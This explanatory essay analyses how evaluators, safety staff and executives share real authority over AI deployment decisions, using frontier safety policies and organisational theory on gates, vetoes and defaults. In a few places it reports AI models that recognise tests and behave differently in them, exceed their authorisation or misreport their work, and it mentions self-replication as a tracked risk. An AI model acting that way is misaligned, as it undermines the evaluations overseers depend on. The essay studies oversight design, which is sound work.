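# How technical specialists influence deployment decisions in AI organisations

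## What a deployment decision is and who takes part in it

Deployment is the step at which a company puts an artificial intelligence (AI) model to practical use. A deployment decision settles who may use the model, for what purposes and under which conditions. In many of the companies that build the most capable models, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names has the right to make this decision. To find out whether the model is ready, a chief executive who holds that right depends on the people who tested it, built its safeguards and run the computers it works on. These people are specialists, whose influence rests on technical knowledge of the model or its infrastructure. They often shape the outcome more than their rank would suggest, though executives sometimes overrule them. The question is how far they decide in practice, by what means, and how much changes when they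 gain the right to stop a release.

### One model, several decisions

A company usually makes the deployment decision in stages. Researchers first use a new model in closed test environments. The company may then let its staff use it for ordinary work, offer it to a limited set of customers, open it to the public and later restrict or withdraw it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

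Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. External deployment is use by customers or the public. Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders know very little about internal deployment. It may matter just as much as external deployment, because companies use their newest models internally first, often for AI research, and may never release some of them.

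Limited access lets a company start with customers it has vetted and watch for abuse before giving more people access. The company can still withdraw the model while it runs on the company's own machines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes xAI's policy, which allows for temporarily shutting down a system if keeping it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, so withdrawing the model has little effect.

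At each of these points the company can go ahead, wait or attach conditions. In September 2026 OpenAI kept its GPT-6.1 Astra model from the public because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, a six-week delay applies until January, when the company will review its progress and extend the delay if it is not satisfied.

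### The people involved

Evaluators plan and run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. They cannot test a model in every situation it will meet, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* uses proxies, such as fixed sets of tasks, observations from real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The results need interpreting because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. It is hard to guess whether it will behave better or worse in the test. OpenAI found, for example, that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

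Somebody must also decide which score should cause alarm. This is calibration, which means setting a test or threshold so that its result corresponds to the risk. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in late 2025, the duties listed by SiliconANGLE (2025) included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds, so the same person would help set the thresholds and evaluate models against them.

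Safety researchers study why models misbehave and develop safeguards, the measures that lower a model's risk, such as misuse filters, access limits and monitoring. Security engineers protect the model's weights from theft and keep the model out of systems it isn't permitted to use. Reliability engineers keep the service running and can judge whether it will handle the traffic at launch. Product managers explain what customers want and when the company hopes to release the model. Executives weigh all this against money, reputation and competitors' actions. The board of directors oversees the executives and learns about the model mostly from reports.

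Outside testers depend on the company for access. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the testers will receive what each evaluation requires, which can include intermediate versions of a model, source code, training data and conversations with the responsible engineers. Transluce will also look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations.

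A specialist can also be an executive. According to METR, Cohere's chief executive has delegated the final say on whether products are safe, secure and ready for customers to the company's chief scientist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who now runs Anthropic, recalls starting out as a biologist, joining the field of AI in 2014 and working on its risks by 2016. Such executives need less help from their staff to understand technical findings, but they still rely on others for the results on any particular model.

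### From a finished training run to a release

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for testing its most capable models and responding to the results. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic (2026) dates its own first version to September of that year. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

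Of these policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about who does what, and a generic model of a deployment decision can follow it. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*), but in November it still named the same advisory group and board committee as its reviewers.

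| Step | Who supplies information | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can hold or stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Evaluators, sometimes outside testers | Nobody yet | Evaluators, on method | Evaluators, while required tests remain unfinished |
| Capability review | Evaluators, through a report | Advisory group | Advisory group, on whether the model has crossed a threshold | Advisory group, by asking for deeper tests |
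| Safeguard review | Safety researchers and security engineers | Advisory group | Advisory group, on whether the safeguards suffice | Advisory group, by asking for more evidence |
| Release | Advisory group | Advisory group | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
| Board review | Executives | No set role | Board | Board |

Where the advisory group appears in the last column, its hold lasts only as long as the executives respect it.

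Evaluators run the model at its highest settings and use a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, because a determined misuser would look for ways around refusals. The first tests are automated. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that may indicate the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards or a new decision. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the ability to give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

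Required tests act as a gate, a point where work may not continue until a specified test, report or approval is complete. Companies also use gates in training. When OpenAI tightened its requirements for training runs in August 2026, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the runs met the new requirements, Business Today reported.

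The evaluators next write a capabilities report, with the results and any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. They decide which oddities to mention, although their formal role is only to supply information. Few readers could repeat the tests to check the report.

The advisory group, made up of senior staff from across the company, then considers the report. It may find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to break the model's defences. OpenAI asks the group to judge all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine the finding. The default rule is therefore important, because it determines whether the model ships or waits if nobody decides or the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026,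 reports that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. This cautious default triggers safeguards but does not by itself stop a release.

A model over the threshold needs a second report, on safeguards. This report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to protective measures, gives evidence of how well the measures work and estimates the remaining risk. It comes close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other dangerous industries already rely on safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as still an aspiration for AI training. After reading the safeguards report, the advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for further tests of the safeguards, or judge them inadequate and propose other conditions.

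The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The advisers cannot block it by withholding their view, because OpenAI expressly denies them the ability to "filibuster" and lets its leadership decide without them. The leadership also appoints the advisers to one-year terms. A safety committee of the board can demand reports and review the decision, and the board may reverse it. If the company later lets customers retrain the model, adds a major feature or publishes the weights, the model goes back for testing because the old reports may no longer apply.

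### Advice, delay, sign-off and veto

The advisory group's recommendation is advice, meaning an opinion that the person deciding may ignore, however serious its wording. Overruling the group can still be awkward for an executive because colleagues may find out. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

A delay postpones a deployment decision without settling it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes this testimony as limited evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit is trying to do its oversight job. The requests for data may be more telling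 than the formal requests for delay, because they can hold up a launch without anyone opposing it.

Sign-off is an approval that the rules require before work may continue. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's risk reports go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, for approval. The two then decide the deployment plans that follow. An officer can stop the work by refusing to sign, but only if nobody else may sign instead, waive the requirement or replace the officer.

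A veto is the right to stop a decision that others have approved. In OpenAI's published sequence, the board has a veto because it can reverse a release, but no specialist below the board has one. A release that needs a sign-off waits until someone gives it, whereas a veto holder has to object to stop a release, quite possibly after the company has announced a launch date.

All of this concerns formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and economists have modelled how it can lie with someone other than the person who holds the right. A chief executive who follows the evaluators' findings every time keeps the formal authority but gives them much of the real authority. The evaluators' influence is less clear when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research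 for its model Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Subjective assessments make the assessor harder to replace but also easier to contradict, since an executive who would hesitate to dispute a measurement may feel free to dispute a judgement.

Outsiders have difficulty seeing who has real authority over a deployment decision. A specialist with management rank publicly explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, while CBS News attributed it to the company. Jain's staff may have made the decision, recommended it or only explained it afterwards.

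Researchers have to study the question indirectly. Theory can show the conditions under which specialists' knowledge gives them control over a decision, but not how often those conditions hold in an AI company. Test schedules and thresholds show how much specialists have decided before an executive reads the report. Written rules show little beyond who has formal authority. Records of particular decisions to hold a model back or release it despite doubts show who prevailed, but mostly in disputes bitter or important enough to become public. Refusals and resignations indicate what staff do once their advice has failed. Interviews and surveys cover more ordinary cases, but depend on what people are willing to report about their own workplace. Drug regulators, space agencies and operators of large software services have much longer experience of sign-offs and vetoes. Their records give some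 idea of how such powers work over decades, though these organisations may not resemble an AI company.

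## Theories of how expertise and vetoes give power

### Power over what the rules leave open

Much of the theory about specialists' power goes back to the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of French tobacco factories, which he began in 1956. The factories belonged to a state monopoly. Rules prescribed each worker's tasks, and seniority determined who got which job. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, Crozier explains that such rules take away most of a supervisor's power, because supervisors who cannot change anybody's tasks or prospects have little to offer or threaten. But the machines broke down unpredictably, and only the maintenance workers could repair them. Everyone in production therefore depended on these workers, even though they had no formal authority over production. The lower supervisors mostly withdrew. Crozier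 found that they rarely held strong opinions and took no pride in any part of their work.

Crozier concluded that people gain power by controlling whatever uncertainty the rules have failed to remove. The fewer such uncertainties there are, the more power each one gives. Low-ranking employees in French public agencies could sometimes settle important matters simply because they happened to hold a strategic post. Experts are especially powerful in heavily regulated organisations, as long as nobody can reduce their own task to rules. Unlike the tobacco monopoly Crozier studied, an AI company gives few of its staff detailed instructions. Its release process probably comes closest, since the company sets the steps, reports and thresholds in advance, but somebody still has to judge what an odd test result means.

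Centralisation adds to the effect. To shield decisions from personal pressure, the organisations Crozier studied moved them up to people without first-hand knowledge of the problem, while employees who had that knowledge lacked the right to act on it. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, reports Crozier's finding that decision-makers at a postal cheque centre needed information from others who had no interest in passing it on. She also stresses that Crozier saw power as part of a relationship. In his view, a person has power over those who need his cooperation, and has more power the less he needs from them, because he is then free to help or not.

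Employees can also use rules to bargain with managers. French civil servants sometimes paralysed their offices by following every instruction to the letter, reminding managers that rules cannot cover everything. Crozier credits the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner with noticing that supervisors and subordinates can both bargain by insisting on a rule or agreeing to suspend it. An evaluator who insists on every required test can similarly hold up a launch without openly opposing it, while one who accepts shortened testing does the launch team a favour. Employees can also gain power by refusing to work altogether, because managers depend on their cooperation.

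In Crozier's account, other groups resent the privileges of experts who hold this kind of power, and press for more rules and centralisation to end those privileges. A company that depends on one evaluator's judgement has a similar reason to ask for written procedures and automated tests.

Mechanic, an American sociologist, asked in 1962 why secretaries, hospital attendants and even prison inmates can have more power than their position suggests. He traced this power to their access to people, information and "instrumentalities", roughly the organisation's equipment and resources. It also helps to have been there a long time, hold a central position, be hard to replace, and show effort and interest. An engineer who has looked after the same evaluation code for years, when nobody else wanted the job, has most of these advantages.

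*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) attributes a department's power to how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace and how central it is to the flow of work. A department with all three qualities controls what others need to do their jobs. In an example from the paper, quoted in KBManage's *Strategic Contingency*, an engineering department gains power by quickly repairing faults that would disrupt work on several products. A reliability engineer who restores a failed training run is in almost the same position. A safety researcher may know just as much but have far less influence if no step in the release process depends on her findings.

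The evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalled in 1989 that his group had obtained clear results when it tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which all had the same easily understood departments. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found only partial support for a modified version. The theory is probably harder to apply to AI companies than to breweries, because AI companies often reorganise and move people between teams.

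In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, Clegg argues that the theory is open to an older complaint about contingency theories, that they neglect how people in organisations pursue and use power. This matters for release decisions because evaluators are central to the process only while it requires their tests, and executives can add or drop required tests.

In *Actors and Systems*, Crozier and Friedberg (1980) distinguish the "objective" uncertainties of technology and markets from artificial ones, such as the distribution of authority, information channels and legal constraints. They argue that the artificial uncertainties can counterbalance the objective ones. A veto is an artificial uncertainty because everyone who wants to launch has to wonder whether its holder will object, even though the veto gives her no knowledge. Executives can raise a specialist's power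 by granting her a veto, or lower it by sending the test results to somebody else first.

In *Structure in 5's*, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg (1980) identifies a different source of influence, standardising other people's work. He divides an organisation into an operating core that does the basic work, a strategic apex at the top, a middle line of managers, support staff and a technostructure of analysts who do the standardising. These analysts may have no authority over anyone, but they gain some of a manager's control whenever a written procedure or a measured output replaces the manager's supervision.

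Crozier's maintenance workers were powerful because nobody could standardise their work, while Mintzberg's analysts are powerful because they standardise the work of others. Evaluators can have both kinds of power, because training teams have to work to the thresholds they set and the company needs their judgement when a result is ambiguous. The two can conflict, because the more completely evaluators write down and automate their tests, the more widely other teams can follow them, but the easier it also becomes to run the tests without their designers.

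### When the superior does not know the facts

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a mathematical model of one superior and one subordinate to calculate how often the subordinate really decides, which the sociologists give no way to do.

The superior and the subordinate can carry out one of several projects or do nothing. At first the projects all look alike, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking one at random. Each then makes an effort to find out more. The superior learns the value of every project with probability E and the subordinate with probability e; otherwise they learn nothing. The subordinate then proposes a project. If the superior knows the values, she chooses the project that suits her best, whatever he has proposed. If only the subordinate knows them, she accepts his proposal, because her own guess would probably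 turn out worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a chief executive has a 20% chance of learning what she needs to know about a new AI model, and her head of evaluations has a 90% chance, so E = 0.2 and e = 0.9. She has the formal right to decide in every case, but she decides from her own knowledge in 20% of them. He decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the remaining 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%, neither of them knows, and the default rule applies.

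Now suppose she gives him the right to decide. He decides whenever he knows the facts, which is 90% of the time, and takes her suggestion in the 2% of cases where only she knows them. The transfer makes a difference only in the 18% of cases where both know the facts, and only if they disagree. A veto would give him less power, because he could stop a release but not order one.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a separate quantity, α, measures how far the two agree. It is the share of the superior's best possible profit that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. In a simple version of the model, it is also the probability that both prefer the same project. If α is 0.9, the chief executive in the example overrules her specialist in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8% of cases. If α is 0.5, she overrules him in 9%. When a company's executives almost never overrule their evaluators, the reason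 may be that the evaluators share their aims or that the executives rarely know enough to object, and the number of disputes is not enough to tell which. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates don't bother to propose projects that the boss is certain to reject.

Agreement also determines what it costs the superior to rely on somebody else. If B is her profit from her own favourite project, she can expect

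EB + (1 − E)eαB

before she subtracts the cost of her own investigation. In the example this comes to 0.848B when α is 0.9 and to only 0.56B when α is 0.5. One might think that she should always try to learn more, but there are two reasons why she might not.

One reason a decision-maker may not check a specialist's advice is that her time is scarce. Her gain from learning the facts herself is (1 − αe)B, where α is the chance that the specialist's preferred option is also hers, e is the chance that the specialist knows the facts, and B is her benefit from getting her preferred option. If e is 0.9, her gain is 0.19B when α is 0.9 and 0.55B when α is 0.5. She therefore has least reason to check on a capable specialist who wants what she wants.

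The other reason is that her knowledge weakens the specialist's incentive to learn the facts. He benefits from his effort only when she does not know enough to impose her own choice, so his reward for learning the facts is (1 − E)b, where b is his benefit from getting his favourite project. Suppose that e, his chance of learning them, is proportional to this reward. If she raises E from 0.2 to 0.5, his reward drops from 0.8b to 0.5b, and e drops from 0.9 to about 0.56. When α is 0.9, her expected profit falls from 0.848B to about 0.753B. When α is 0.5, it rises from 0.56B to about 0.64B. Knowing less can therefore increase her expected profit, provided that the specialist mostly shares her aims.

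A superior can't credibly promise not to interfere, because once she knows the facts and dislikes a proposal, she will want to overrule it. Her restraint is more believable if she is too busy to interfere. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best to give superiors more subordinates than they can properly supervise, since overload commits them to leaving people alone. Free time would not have the same effect, because a superior could always give it up to intervene. A superior can also build a reputation for overruling people only in important matters. The release of a flagship AI model is an important matter, so an evaluator is more likely to be overruled on it than on the design of a test.

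In the model, a superior also tends to delegate decisions that matter little to her and a great deal to the subordinate. She tends to keep decisions when she cannot trust him or already knows the subject well. OpenAI's published procedure fits this pattern, since evaluators decide on test methods and the chief executive decides on release.

So far, the subordinate's only private information has been his knowledge of the projects. Aghion and Tirole also let him pass on early information that would make it easier for the superior to investigate for herself. He gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of his best possible benefit that he gets from her favourite project. With e at 0.9, their interests would have to agree almost completely. Otherwise he does better to withhold the information and let her accept his proposals. A subordinate with formal authority can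 share it safely, because a better-informed superior can help him but cannot overrule him. A veto gives a specialist part of this protection and might make him more open, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that the result would hold in every extension of their model.

Formal authority can also make the specialist less diligent if he has a comfortable fallback that he can choose without investigating. Refusing a release might be one, since few people get blamed for a disaster that did not occur. In the example, his reward for learning the facts is 0.8b when the chief executive makes the final decision. Suppose he makes it instead, and refusal is worth 0.3b to him, more than he would get from her favourite option. His reward for learning the facts falls to 0.7b, so he investigates less. Aghion and Tirole propose ruling out the fallback in advance or letting somebody veto it under set conditions.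 For an AI company, this could mean that a refusal counts only if the specialist gives evidence for it.

### Several reviewers in a row

A release usually needs approval from more than one person, and each may wrongly reject or accept it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure combines these errors. A project needs every reviewer's approval in a hierarchy, but only one approval in what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison to committees, in which a set number of members must agree, and accounts for the cost of each extra evaluation.

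Suppose two reviewers each pass 90% of good AI models and 30% of bad ones, and make mistakes independently. If both must approve a model, 81% of good models pass (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If one approval is enough, a model fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 99% of good models pass and 51% of bad ones.

| Approval needed | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass |
|---|---|---|
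| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Either of two | 99% | 51% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Both of two | 81% | 9% |
| All three | 72.9% | 2.7% |

A specialist's veto adds a strict gate, one that every model must pass before release. Each added gate stops more bad models and more good ones, but it stops fewer additional bad models than the gate before it. In an example with 1,000 candidate models, 900 good and 100 bad, the second gate stops 21 more bad models and 81 more good ones, or about four good models for each bad one. The third stops about 6 more bad models and 73 more good ones, or nearly twelve for each. A company should want the third gate only if one bad release does more than about twelve times as much damage as one needless hold. This is easy to believe of a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, but not of one that sometimes gives sloppy answers. A committee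 in which two of three members must agree stops more bad models and fewer good ones than a single reviewer, but it lets through more than twice as many bad models as two strict gates.

Small exceptions can turn a strict approval rule into a loose one. If a manager who can't get one officer's signature may ask another, either approval is enough, and the share of bad models that pass rises from 9% to 51%. The same happens if a team may resubmit a rejected model and the second verdict is as independent of the first as a new reviewer's would be. Rivalry between companies can also have this effect. If two companies have equally dangerous models and one reviewer each, at least one model is released unless both reviewers refuse.

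All these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If every reviewer instead follows the same evaluation report, they all approve the bad models that pass its tests and reject the good models that fail them. Two gates, or ten, then pass 90% of good models and 30% of bad ones, the same as one gate.

In practice, reviewers will share only part of their evidence. If they all follow the same report in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, two gates let through 19.5% of bad models and three let through about 16%. Adding more gates cannot bring the figure below 15%. An AI model that recognises tests and behaves better in them could produce this kind of shared mistake, because everyone who relies on the tests would make the same error. A second test by different people using different methods may therefore be worth more than several further approvals based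 on the first report.

Reviewers may also take less care when they know that others will look. Aghion and Tirole find something similar when several superiors share the profit from a project: each is tempted to leave the investigation to the others, and under common assumptions about the effort involved, they end up knowing less as a group. Suppose that two reviewers each relax until they pass 95% of good models and 55% of bad ones. Together they pass about 90% of good models and 30% of bad ones, no better than a single careful reviewer. Reviewers who want different things can instead take more care, because they have reason to investigate for themselves and distrust each other's recommendations. The chance of a veto also rises. A safety officer and a product manager who both have to sign may be a better check than two safety officers, though with more delay and bad temper.

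### When nobody decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, no project goes ahead when neither person knows the facts, because acting blindly could be disastrous. An AI company can choose a different default. In the example with E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, neither person knows the facts about 8% of models, so the default alone determines whether those models all ship or all wait.

Defaults also determine what a reviewer's silence means. Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of good models and 30% of bad ones, but is too busy to answer before the deadline in one case out of five. If silence counts as refusal, 72% of good models and 24% of bad ones pass. If it counts as consent, the figures rise to 92% and 44%. The share of bad models that pass almost doubles, although her skill and workload are the same. An organisation can therefore weaken a reviewer without changing her formal rights, by giving her more to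 read than she has time for and letting work go ahead if she doesn't reply. Where silence means refusal, the same overload strengthens her, because people have to seek her attention.

A superior who knows nothing about the projects can still benefit from refusing proposals by default. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one project would seriously harm her and the subordinate can prove which one it is. She approves his proposal only if he has ruled out the harmful project. This gives him a reason to produce the evidence, so she need not investigate herself. A safety case works in much the same way, as long as the executive can tell whether the evidence supports the claim.

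Some companies let work begin without prior approval and allow a superior to stop it later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. It gives subordinates more freedom than prior approval does, because reversing a choice causes losses of its own. If a reversal loses the company 5 and a better choice would gain it 2, the superior will let the original choice stand even when she knows it is wrong. She would step in if the gain were 10. Similarly, a board that may reverse a release after the fact will probably tolerate many releases that it would not have approved beforehand, once customers have begun to use the model. Nobody can reverse a release after the model's weights are public, so any control over it has to be exercised beforehand.

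Deadlines have the same effect. In another version of the model, the superior starts to investigate only after the subordinate has made his proposal, and the product earns nothing while she investigates. The sooner a better product will replace it, the less time she spends checking. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she accepts his proposal at once. Four weeks of checks would take up a third of the useful life of an AI model that competitors overtake in twelve weeks, but only a twelfth if it stays competitive for forty-eight. Such competition should give more real authority to specialists who have finished their work. It doesn't help those still running tests, who lose their say when time runs out if the AI model ships by default.

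Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a subordinate might deliberately delay a proposal to leave his superior less time to examine it. They do not work this out formally, and they note that a late proposal could make her suspicious. Launch teams could try this with evaluators by handing over the final version of a model only a few days before the announced launch date.

### What this predicts for AI companies

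The percentages in these examples are invented, and the theories contain no estimate of how often an AI company's executives understand a test result or how often its reviewers are wrong. The theories describe what can happen and provide expectations to compare with the evidence.

Specialists should have the most influence where executives are busy, test results are hard to interpret, and few other people could repeat the tests. If the chief executive's chance of learning the facts rose from 20% to 60%, and the specialist worked just as hard, the specialist's share of the decisions would fall from 72% to 36%. Anthropic's chief executive, a former researcher, may therefore leave his evaluators less room than a chief executive from sales would, even if both companies had the same written rules. Automation should also reduce evaluators' influence once anyone can run the tests and read the results,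 though least where the results still need interpretation.

Reliability engineers are closer to Crozier's maintenance workers. They control whether the service works on launch day, and their warning that it will not is hard to ignore. But this gives them more power over the launch date and the number of customers than over judgements of whether the AI model is safe. Security engineers are in between, because a weakness they discover can be a reason to delay the launch or never to publish the weights.

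A formal veto should usually make little visible difference. It matters when an executive understands the specialist's evidence but still wants to go ahead, which in the example can happen in at most 18% of cases and probably happens in far fewer. Those cases could still include the most dangerous releases. So a veto that nobody has used for years may be worthless, or it may have discouraged people from proposing releases that the specialist would have stopped.

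Some of the assumptions fit AI companies badly. Aghion and Tirole's investigators learn either everything or nothing, and they know which. The staff of an AI company each learn a part. An evaluator may know how much a model helps with a dangerous task, a security engineer how easily someone could steal it, and the chief executive what a competitor will release next month. If nobody puts the parts together, the company may lack the information the decision depends on, even though each piece is known to someone on its staff. An evaluator can also be confident and wrong. If his chance of knowing the facts is really 50% rather than 90%, a chief executive who accepts his advice will ship or hold many models based on a guess.

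The calculation with gates assumes that each verdict is the reviewer's honest opinion. Real reviewers may exaggerate a danger to be heard, or tone it down after talking to their manager. Executives also influence the verdicts by choosing the reviewers, and a company bound by a veto may look for someone more accommodating to hold it. The calculation also leaves out time. Each extra gate adds days to a real launch, and as the announced date approaches, pressure grows to let somebody else sign or to skip the last review. Either would bring back the looser arrangement that the gate was meant to replace.

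Another limit is that Aghion and Tirole's α measures only how far the specialist's preferred choice serves the superior, and leaves out the interests of people outside the company who bear the risk. This measure would be high in a company whose executives and evaluators all owned shares and wanted to launch before competitors. The executives would rarely disagree with the evaluators and would have little reason to check their work.

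## Test schedules, thresholds and calibration as sources of control

AI companies' published procedures show where specialists have to use their own judgement before an executive sees a result. They have to decide when testing starts, which tests to run, how hard to push the model, which score should cause alarm and how to describe the outcome. Each choice can change what the executive believes about the model.

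### When testing starts

Early frontier safety policies tied testing to computing power. OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective" training compute doubled, according to a forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* says that Anthropic tested models once they reached four times the compute of the last model tested. A sixteenfold increase would trigger four rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and two under Anthropic's. Both rules depend on staff judgement, because staff have to estimate how much compute a better algorithm is worth before they know whether a new round is due.

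Elapsed time can also trigger an assessment. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive assessment once a model had received three months of improvements after its main training. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months, because the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The extension gave evaluators more time for each assessment, but it also allowed a model to change for longer before anyone assessed it in full.

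Companies now also test when a model moves to a new stage of use. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic has begun to assess important new algorithms for safety before using them in training, and that Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments before training or internal deployment. External testing often happens later than the company's own. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies when external safety tests took place, one said the testers had finished before staff began to use the model widely, another said they had finished afterwards, and a third said they had completed only some kinds of test beforehand.

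Anthropic has separate checks for internal deployment. The system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its test results, includes an alignment assessment carried out before internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review that precedes staff use. Anthropic also waits 14 days before a new model helps to build its successors. A fixed wait gives evaluators time without their having to ask for it, although two weeks may be too short for slow work such as laboratory studies.

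When a deadline runs from a determination, whoever makes the determination also controls the deadline. Anthropic, for example, must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model led to a dispute about an earlier version of this rule. Staff began to use the model on 24 February 2026, and the company published its risk analysis 42 days later, on 7 April. The post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke its policy. It also raises the possibility that giving a few outside customers access had already counted as public deployment, which would have required an analysis at once.

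### Choosing tests and drawing out ability

Evaluators begin with a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about. At OpenAI the advisory group approves the threat models, and evaluators then develop or adopt tests to match. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Evaluators must also be able to measure the capability. A danger that nobody knows how to test for can therefore be left out of routine tracking, which gives the people who design tests some control over which dangers the company tracks.

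OpenAI used these criteria in April 2025 to sort capabilities into groups. It put a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help among its "research categories", which it studies but does not routinely test against a threshold. It removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through rules on model behaviour and political use (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

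The category also determines which teams have work to finish. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement needs stronger security. One that reaches "High" in cybersecurity needs stronger security, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment (the pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. An evaluator who finds that a model can automate cyberattacks may therefore delay a launch to staff that a finding about AI research would not have delayed.

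According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, an Anthropic paper from November 2026 argues that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A model can refuse a dangerous request at first and then help after the user has rephrased it several times. Longer conversations take more effort to test and score, so evaluators have to decide where the effort is worthwhile. OpenAI uses automated tests for frequent releases and occasional deeper studies to check that the automated tests still work. After reports that the company had shortened its reviews, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had helped it to strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

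Evaluators must then draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A model may fail a task because it lacks a suitable tool or has not been trained on that kind of task, and someone determined to misuse the model could fix either problem. Anthropic's first policy contained numbers for this work, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect of real adversaries. It also dropped the idea of board approval for particular tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often.

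Both changes gave the people who run the tests more discretion. They illustrate Crozier's point that experts gain power where the rules leave something open. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the changes, since fixed testing rules soon go out of date, but the changes also left the board with less to check the evaluators against.

### Reading a borderline score

Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete a certain task at least 50% of the time. Evaluators give the model 100 separate attempts, and it succeeds in 46. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the success rate is

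√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 36% to 56%. Intervals calculated in this way contain the true success rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments. This one includes the threshold, so the test has not settled the matter, and someone must judge. The company could adopt any of three rules:

| Rule | Successes in 100 that count as crossing | Verdict on 46 |
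|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold unless the interval lies wholly below it | 41 or more | Over |
| Go by the measured score | 50 or more | Under |
| Under the threshold unless the interval lies wholly above it | 60 or more | Under |

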